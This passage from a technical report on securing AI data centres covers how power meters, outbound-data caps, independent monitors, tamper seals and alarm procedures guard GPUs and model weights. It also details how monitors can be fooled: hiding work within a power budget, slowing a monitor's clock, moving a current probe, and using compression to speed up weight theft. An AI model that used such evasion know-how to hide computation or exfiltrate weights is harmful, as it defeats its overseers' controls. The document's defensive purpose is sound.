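In the remaining 58% of the time, the GPU could run a simpler number format at twice the speed and do 1.16 times (0.58 × 2) as much work as it could in the whole period at the declared format. The meter therefore cannot rule out that much hidden work.

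The figure of 1.16 assumes that everything favours the cheater at once, which may be impossible in practice. In an experiment, dishonest runs hid up to 0.41 of the GPU's capacity while using the same total energy as honest runs. The worst case for this GPU is therefore probably somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16. Both figures are too high for a power meter to be much use on its own.

Extra knowledge or assumptions reduce the limit, with each row of the table adding to the one above:

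| What the checker knows or assumes | Largest hidden computation (β) |
|---|---|
| Power use and the declared job's number format | 1.16 |
| The declared job's energy cost, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two measured language-model workloads | 0.071 |
| The GPU was never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 |

The fall to 0.34 depends on knowing the GPU's clock speed, because voltage and energy per operation both rise with it. If the clock speed is unknown, re-running the job leaves the limit at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say that no trustworthy way to observe the clock is ready for use, though an antenna near the rack might eventually provide one.

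The measurements came from the GPU's own energy counter. That is reasonable in a laboratory where nobody is cheating, but the method is supposed to replace this kind of reported value. An external meter would also record power supply losses and energy used for cooling, so the limit would probably be higher. The figures apply to one GPU model, and the researchers do not extend them to a whole data centre.

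Some of this is easier for a company worried about its own servers, because it knows which job it meant to run and can repeat it on a GPU it trusts. But even 0.059 of an A100's capacity is about 18 trillion operations per second. This method could help to rule out a large secret job, such as an intruder training a model on stolen GPU time, but an implant that copies files or changes a few numbers would need much less computing power.

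### A hardware cap on outbound data

A limit on outgoing data gives a stronger guarantee because bits are easier to count than operations. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network by any method. This is true whether the attacker used a BMC, a GPU or an employee's password.

The SL5 draft standard's hardware limit on outgoing data applies to Weight Enclaves, which are isolated networks containing the systems that need direct access to model weights. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation choose the rate based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

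Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top openly available models at around one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At one megabit per second, sending that much takes:

8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

| Cap on outbound data | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time if compression reduces it to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
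| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 2.3 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |

The last column is included because *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compression can make theft considerably easier. The reduction to a quarter is illustrative. An owner should base the cap on the smallest version of the model that would still be useful to a thief, which may be much smaller than the original file.

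#### What the cap costs

The method works only if legitimate output is much smaller than the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues say that an organisation needs other controls if it is not. At four bytes per token, one megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens of uncompressed text per second, enough for about 600 people each receiving 50 tokens per second. That might suit a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research, which is the standard's main concern, but not a chatbot with a billion users.

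The allowance for outgoing data can be stretched in several ways. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave and removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave. Larger transfers would have to go out on encrypted physical media. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing text, which shrinks far more than weights usually do. It also suggests having a weaker model outside write the full text, with the most capable model sending only very short answers to its questions. Some companies already limit outgoing data, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* names Anthropic as one.

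The cap offers little protection for small secrets. At one megabit per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send, and a 10-megabyte folder of research notes takes 80 seconds. The cap also does not prevent sabotage, and neither does a network tap.

A limit on how fast data can leave the enclave has to cover every route out, including the management network that the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) use. The component that enforces the limit also has to be outside the servers, because a limit set in a network card's firmware is only as trustworthy as that firmware. A link that physically cannot carry more than the permitted rate would be safer than a fast link with an adjustable limit, because an attacker would have no setting to change.

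A cap also makes detection more useful because it gives the owner weeks to notice a theft. Under a cap of one megabit per second, a thief who used only 1% of the permitted traffic to avoid attention would need about 25 years to send a terabyte. Network monitoring can therefore protect the weights without detecting every small leak, provided it makes large leaks risky enough that the remaining ones are too slow to matter.

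### When doubt is enough to cause failure

Some monitoring serves someone other than the owner, such as a rival state that wants proof that a data centre is keeping to an agreement. Barnett argues that a high perceived chance of subversion could effectively undermine mutual checking. A government that merely suspects its rival can defeat the monitors has a reason to stop cooperating, even if nobody has defeated them.

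The alternatives are much less attractive. Barnett suggests that states might have to give each other full access to the work on their chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm that the power is off. This would remove the need for a sophisticated monitor, but the chips would earn their owners nothing while off.

This is a serious objection to relying on any single sensor, especially given the results for power meters. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, arguing that several methods together can build confidence that a data centre is not secretly carrying out a large training run. Examples include keeping records of chip use, repeating some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and limiting data transfer. More physical access, such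 as inspections, can often make up for weak technology. But they expect most of the methods they consider to need years of development, and doubt that power use alone would identify a chip's work if a state was trying to hide it.

Several weak layers can be hard to defeat together, because an attacker has to get past all of them at the same time. For example, to keep the pressure rising unnoticed, the early version of Stuxnet had to deal with the operators' screens, the exhaust valves and the sensors on the pipes carrying gas in and out. Langner considers the result so over-engineered that a small change to the plant's configuration could have made it useless or caused a crash that revealed it. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group. The attackers switched to a simpler attack on rotor speed, which was easier to discover.

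That does not fully answer Barnett, because a state may know an attack would be expensive and still believe its rival can afford it. The problem is smaller for a company checking its own servers, since it doesn't have to convince anybody else. If a power sensor and a network tap both record something odd on one machine, the company can disconnect it and read its flash chips directly, and a false alarm only takes one server offline for a few hours.

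## How should a monitor be built and run so that its alarms can be trusted?

An owner can trust a monitor's alarms if an attacker who controls the server can't also control the monitor, and if staff keep testing the monitor and confirm each alarm by other means. Putting the monitor on separate hardware helps but isn't enough, because a BMC is also separate hardware and attackers have used BMCs to break into servers.

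### What independence requires

A monitor can be independent of a server in one respect but completely dependent on it in another. The table lists the main conditions for independence and an easy way to lose each.

| Condition | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| Its own chip and firmware | The monitor runs a common software package that the BMC also runs, so one flaw opens both |
| Its own sensor | The monitor takes its readings from the server's power supplies or BMC |
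| Its own power | The server feeds the monitor, so whoever controls the server's power can switch it off |
| Its own clock | The monitor takes the time from the server |
| A reporting path the server can't alter | Reports travel through the server's network card or the BMC's management network |
| Different administrators and update keys | One stolen password or signing key opens both |
| A different supplier | One company makes both, or two brands buy the same part |

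A monitor that relies on timing needs a clock that the attacker cannot slow, a requirement that is easy to overlook. In the timed memory check on Arduino boards, removing malicious code before the checksum delayed the start by about 8 ms, well over the 2 ms limit. If the attacker had slowed the receiver's clock to a fifth of its normal speed, the receiver would have measured a delay of about 1.6 ms and raised no alarm.

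The monitor should have its own power supply, because anyone with the BMC's password can switch the server off and on. A monitor that shares the server's supply may still be restarting when the server's firmware starts, which is when an altered start-up would be easiest to measure.

Reports may have to cross equipment that an attacker controls, so the monitor should sign and number each one. The attacker can still delay or delete reports, but can't change them unnoticed, and a gap in the numbers reveals a deletion. The receiver also has to raise an alarm when reports stop arriving, as Copilot's laptop did when the card stopped responding.

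Separate administration is probably the condition that companies most often fail to maintain. A company can buy a well-designed monitor from a new supplier and then connect it to the same login system as everything else. Anyone who steals an administrator's password can then alter a server and turn off its monitor's alarms. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve critical operations on protected models, because this limits what one compromised person can do. The same rule would suit changes to a monitor's threshold and reference as well as its firmware, because a bad threshold can make a monitor miss an attack even when its firmware is genuine.

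### The BMC and Cisco's Trust Anchor

In theory, a BMC meets several of these conditions, and it has its own sensors. SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers* describes it as a processor that monitors a machine's physical state, including temperature, voltage and fan speeds.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) became a way in for attackers partly because manufacturers let it control the server as well as observe it. On many models the host can also alter the BMC, so an intruder can move from either one to the other.

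Neglect made this worse. CISA lists strong credentials, firmware updates and network separation as protections that owners of BMCs often overlook. The US National Security Agency issued the same guidance, and one of its technical directors, Neal Ziring, made much the same complaint (NSA, 2023). Independent monitors could easily be neglected too, because giving each GPU in a fleet of 10,000 its own monitor adds 10,000 small computers to maintain.

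A component that exists only for security can also fail. The network equipment maker Cisco builds a Trust Anchor module into many of its products to ensure that they start only genuine software. CERT/CC's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019) warned that an attacker with administrator rights could bypass the start-up check and make lasting changes to the root of trust behind it. A second flaw, in a web interface, made the attack possible over a network. The attacker could also block later updates to the module, much as iLOBleed blocked updates on HPE servers. CERT-EU's *Thrangrycat* (2019) added that an attack could leave a device unusable until somebody replaced the hardware.

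According to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*, the security company Red Balloon says the flaw bypasses the Trust Anchor module, but Cisco has publicly disputed that the flaw affects Trust Anchor. Either way, the owner could no longer rely on the start-up check.

The attack matters to monitor designers because it required only administrator rights on the device to defeat its guard. An intruder who wants to alter a device's software usually has those rights already, so the guard gave little protection against the attackers it was most needed for.

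Other security chips have also been broken. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports one expert's recollection that whenever the security community had obtained a hardware security module, a chip or chip region devoted to security, it had managed to break the module's guarantees. That may be a little exaggerated, but the paper also cites a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel Trusted Platform Module in 2020, despite the module's high security certification.

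An owner should therefore plan for the monitor to be compromised at some point. It might then raise no alarms, which would leave the owner more confident but no better protected than without a monitor. It might also take healthy servers offline, raise so many false alarms that staff ignore it, or leak the data it has recorded.

The worst outcome is that the monitor becomes a route into the server, as the BMC did, but designers can rule this out for some types of monitor. For example, a current probe clamped around a cable cannot send the server commands. But a card that reads main memory by DMA can normally write to it too, so an attacker who takes over the card may gain control of the host. This is a strong argument for using passive sensors where they are good enough, and for scrutinizing more powerful monitors much more closely.

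### Links, firmware and seals

#### One-way reporting

A one-way link is built so that data can travel in only one direction. For example, an optical fibre can have a light source at the monitor's end and only a light detector at the other. Even someone with full control of the receiving computer cannot send the monitor a command over the link. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues adapt for AI developers, includes hardware-enforced one-way flows as a way to control where information goes.

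With a one-way link, the monitor can't receive confirmation that a report arrived, so it has to send each one several times. Nobody can update the monitor remotely, either. A compromised monitor can still send secrets out with its reports, so the receiving side has to limit how much data it accepts.

#### Minimal firmware

A monitor that measures current and sends a number needs no web page, user accounts or remote screen. Each of these adds code that may contain a flaw. The remote route into Cisco's products was through a web interface, and many of the BMC flaws are in similar convenience features.

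Storing the monitor's firmware in read-only memory would stop an attacker from changing it, but the owner couldn't fix it either. A reasonable compromise is to keep a very small start-up program in read-only memory and have it accept new firmware only through a physical connection and only if two people have signed it. Updating 10,000 monitors by hand would be slow, which is another reason to keep the firmware so simple that it rarely needs an update.

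Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs partly so that outsiders can examine them. One of their interviewees described a hardware security laboratory that runs about 90% of its test attacks on open-source systems, because those systems are easier to study and their makers tend to be more willing to change them.

#### Tamper-evident mounting

Someone in the server room can defeat even an excellent sensor by moving it. If an attacker slides a current probe off its cable, the reading falls to zero and the owner will probably notice. The owner is less likely to notice if the attacker moves the probe to another cable that carries an imitation of normal current. Kimpson's threat model in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* assumes that the GPU's operator can't touch the probe, so in practice the mounting has to prevent the operator from doing so.

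A tamper-evident enclosure does not keep anyone out, but opening it leaves a mark that is hard to repair. Someone then has to look for the mark. Baker and colleagues suggest routine inspections of a random sample. If somebody has tampered with 1% of the enclosures, inspecting 300 gives a good chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If only one enclosure out of 10,000 has been opened, the same inspection has a 3% chance of finding it. Random sampling therefore suits an inspector looking for large-scale cheating. It's much less useful to a company worried about a thief who needs only one server. That company would do better to inspect every enclosure around its most sensitive machines, or to fit electronic seals that report when they're opened.

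The monitor itself should also be inspected before installation. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. NIST's catalogue lists changes in packaging, specifications or factory location as reasons for closer inspection.

### Testing with known bad cases

A monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report, so, as Kimpson puts it, "a quiet monitor is no evidence of a working one." The remedy is to regularly give the monitor an input that should trigger an alarm and check that the alarm reaches a person.

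Tests need to cover the whole alarm path, because the link, the receiving computer or the staff rota can fail even when the sensor works. To test firmware monitoring, the owner could keep a few servers with harmlessly altered BMC firmware and move their monitors' connections around so that staff do not learn which alarms are tests. Some of the alterations should be very small.

The interval between tests determines how long a failure can go unnoticed. If the owner tests a monitor once a week and it fails silently at a random moment, the failure will go unnoticed for three and a half days on average. The owner can also draw stronger conclusions from a larger number of tests. If a monitor detects all 300 test cases, the owner can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar cases. However, this result is little evidence that the monitor would detect an implant unlike any of the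 tests.

The draft SL5 standard applies the same idea to accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues want organisations to assess a sample before accepting a delivery and confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware and deny the host access to protected memory. A manufacturer's statement that a chip has these features would not be enough.

### When two layers fail together

Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated. Suppose instead that a fifth of each monitor's misses have a cause in common, such as a flaw in a part that both contain. Those shared misses are 2% of all attacks, and each monitor misses another 8% for reasons of its own. The chance that both miss is then approximately:

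2% + (8% × 8%) = 2.6%

The shared fifth is responsible for about three quarters of what gets through. Adding a third monitor helps enormously if all the misses are independent, but barely at all if the third monitor has the same flaw:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by two monitors | Missed by three monitors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
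| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

An owner with two monitors and a 20% overlap would gain more by reducing the overlap to 5% than by buying a third monitor with the same weakness.

These figures also depend on attacks arriving at random. A capable attacker who has studied both monitors will choose a method that both miss, and then the percentages no longer apply. The calculation is more useful for estimating how much a shared weakness reduces detection than for estimating the odds of stopping a particular intruder.

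#### The two-supplier rule

The best-established defence against common causes is to buy from different companies. The SL5 draft requires two network encryptors in a row, following what Thiergart and colleagues call the NSA "Rule of Two". The rule comes from the agency's programme for protecting classified information with commercial products. NSA's *Capability Packages* gives the current version for links between sites, approved in March 2026. It uses "two nested, independent encryption tunnels", so an attacker who breaks the outer tunnel finds data that is still encrypted.

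Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers as different manufacturers, and hope to avoid shared flaws in firmware, hardware design or key handling. Buying from two brands doesn't guarantee this. The 2025 flaw in AMI's BMC firmware affected servers from at least four makers, so a company that bought from two of them could have had the same flaw in both. An owner needs to know which chips and software each product contains. The draft calls for due diligence several levels down the supply chain, although a buyer may struggle to get such detail from a supplier's suppliers.

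Variety also adds complexity, which may lead to configuration mistakes, according to NIST's catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether even several encryptors in a row can secure a long-distance link against a state.

The rule applies imperfectly to monitors because, unlike encryptors, they can raise false alarms. If the owner acts on an alarm from either of two monitors, they miss fewer attacks but get roughly twice as many false alarms. If the owner requires both to agree, false alarms nearly disappear, but two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together fail to confirm 19%. A sensible owner would investigate when either monitor raises an alarm and take drastic steps only when both do.

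### Who owns the monitor?

An operator guarding its own servers and an inspector who distrusts the operator could use the same probe, but would have to run it very differently.

| | Operator guarding its own servers | Inspector who distrusts the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who installs it | A security team that does not administer the servers | The inspector, with the operator watching |
| Who reads it | The security team | The inspector, through a channel that the operator can limit |
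| Who updates it | Two people, with keys kept apart from the server's | Neither side alone |
| Where the reference comes from | The operator's own clean servers | Recordings that the inspector witnesses |
| Main worry | Insiders and suppliers | For the inspector, tampering; for the operator, spying and sabotage |

The operator's difficulty is mostly organisational. No one person should be able to alter both a server and its monitor, and the draft standard already requires two authorised people to be present in rooms that hold protected systems.

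The inspector's case is harder because each side has good reason to suspect the device. The operator could interfere with it, and the inspector could have hidden a microphone or an off switch in it. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use one simple design that they have each examined. The operator would scan every device for additions and take apart a random sample. The inspector would rely on trusted suppliers and tamper-evident enclosures. The operator would also keep the devices off the internet, partly so that the inspector could not easily send a command to many of them at once.

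A firmware update can invalidate the vetting that both sides have completed. Requiring both sides to sign each update would help, although either could then block an urgent repair. For a very simple sensor, it may be better to allow no updates and replace the whole device when necessary.

The reference recording is the other weak point, because the operator controls what the GPU does while the inspector records it. Kimpson says the inspector needs recordings made while the operator cannot train a model, and compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template is a real warhead. An operator guarding its own servers knows which jobs it ran, but still has to be sure that the servers were uncompromised when the recordings were made.

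#### What the monitor gives away

A monitor's recordings can be worth stealing. The SL5 draft requires special power conditioning so that outsiders cannot learn about the work from fluctuations on the power line, and a current probe records those same fluctuations. Its recordings reveal far less than those of a memory monitor, which may have access to the model itself, but they can distinguish training from inference and may show when a big training run started.

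Sending out only conclusions reduces this risk. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 readings per second at 16 bits each:

200,000 × 16 = 3.2 million bits per second

If a data centre limited its total outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the raw recording from a single GPU would need more than three times that limit. Sending one yes-or-no result per second from each of 10,000 GPUs would use about 1% of it.

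An operator can analyse its own recordings inside the protected network and leave them there, but an inspector will be reluctant to accept a yes or no from a computer in the operator's building. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small shared cluster instead. The inspector would supply and secure the computers, while the operator would control what information leaves, block radio signals and check people on their way out. Inspectors would have an escort throughout, as they do in nuclear arms control. This looks workable for a handful of sites, but it would take a lot of effort, and both sides would have to trust their own ability to search the other's equipment.

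### How many alarms are real?

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when compromises are rare. Suppose an attacker has compromised one server out of 10,000, and a monitor detects 99% of compromised servers and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. One round of checks should produce:

- real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10

Only about 9% of the alarms are real (0.99 out of 10.99). The alarms are still very useful because they narrow the search from 10,000 servers to about 11. But staff who investigate ten false alarms for every real one may stop looking carefully.

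A second measurement makes alarms more trustworthy, as long as its errors have different causes from the first's. The table assumes that both measurements are equally accurate.

| Situation | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised server, one measurement | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| The same, and a second measurement with unrelated mistakes agrees | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% |
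| The same, but a fifth of false alarms affect both measurements | 0.98 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 100 compromised servers, one measurement | 99 | 9.9 | 91% |

Legitimate firmware updates that change both the power draw and the contents of the flash chip could be a common cause of false alarms. Maintenance records would explain many of these alarms, but switching the monitors off during updates would be a mistake, because an attacker could time an attack to coincide with one.

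The last row matters after the first confirmed compromise. An attacker who has compromised one server has probably tried others, so an alarm that would earlier have raised only mild suspicion now needs urgent attention, even though the monitor is no more accurate.

#### Alarms per hour

The ten false alarms are for one round of checks, so hourly rounds would produce 240 a day. Monitors that run continuously need a much lower false alarm rate, and no published experiment comes close to demonstrating one.

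Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.35 hours of watching an idle GPU. If that rate carried over to 10,000 GPUs, the owner would get:

10,000 / 8.35 ≈ 1,200 false alarms per hour

Investigating 1,200 alarms an hour at ten minutes each would keep 200 people busy at all times. But that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Kimpson's upper limit, with 95% confidence, is 0.6 alarms per hour for each GPU, or 6,000 an hour across the fleet, but the true figure could also be far below 1,200.

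For a fleet of 10,000 GPUs to produce only one false alarm a day, each GPU could cause one only every 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years. Nobody can test a single GPU for that long, but running all 10,000 for three days without a false alarm would support this rate with 95% confidence. The owner would need to be fairly sure that the fleet was free of compromised firmware and that false alarms on different GPUs were unrelated.

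Stricter alarm rules may reduce false alarms. Kimpson also tried rules ranging from two unusual windows out of three to five out of five. With every rule, the monitor caught every hidden episode and raised at most four false alarms on idle recordings. The test was too short to show how much a stricter rule would reduce them. In a large fleet, a computer would probably have to take the second measurement, and people would see only the cases where both measurements agree.

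### After an alarm

An alarm is a reason to investigate and does not prove an attack. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts a set procedure and may turn out to have an innocent explanation. There seems to be little official guidance on alarms from this kind of monitor, but NIST's advice on firmware recovery and its general security controls cover several of the steps. A reasonable sequence for an owner would be:

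1. **Confirm.** Check the monitor with a known bad case, look for authorised maintenance, and take a second kind of measurement. If a power sensor raised the alarm, the second measurement could be traffic at an outside switch. Another power sensor might repeat the same mistake.
2. **Isolate.** Disconnect the server at the network switches, including the management network and the links to other accelerators. A command sent through the BMC is no substitute, because the BMC may be the compromised part.
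3. **Read the flash chips externally.** Remove all power, connect a separate reader to each chip, and compare the contents with the manufacturer's published firmware. Keep a copy of anything unexpected.
4. **Restore.** Write clean firmware with the same external equipment, in a version that fixes the flaw the attacker used. Replace any part that nobody can read or rewrite reliably.
5. **Replace keys.** Cancel every password and key that the server held, and issue new ones.

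The second and third steps conflict a little. Turning the power off erases code that exists only in memory, which may be the only evidence. Leaving the server on gives an implant time to do damage, such as wiping disks, as iLOBleed did. If a separate monitor can copy the memory, the owner should make the copy after disconnecting the network and before removing power. Otherwise the choice depends on whether the evidence or the data on the machine matters more.

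An alarm may be correct even if the flash chips are clean, because the malicious code may have been only in memory or in a part that the check did not cover. An owner would struggle to read the chips in most drives, network cards and power supplies. For a server that handles model weights, two independent alarms probably justify replacing the suspect parts even if the flash chips are clean.

The owner should cancel the server's old keys as soon as it is isolated, so that a thief can't use them elsewhere. New keys should go onto the server only after its firmware is clean, because an implant could copy them too. The owner should also change any shared BMC password on every server that uses it.

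Someone also needs the authority to act quickly. NIST's catalogue recommends two-person approval for sensitive commands but advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring it where an immediate response is needed. Disconnecting a single server causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so one person on duty could be allowed to do it alone. Two people should have to approve reconnecting the server or changing the monitor's threshold in response to too many alarms. After a repair, the monitor may need a new reference, which the owner should record only once the external reading confirms that the firmware is clean.
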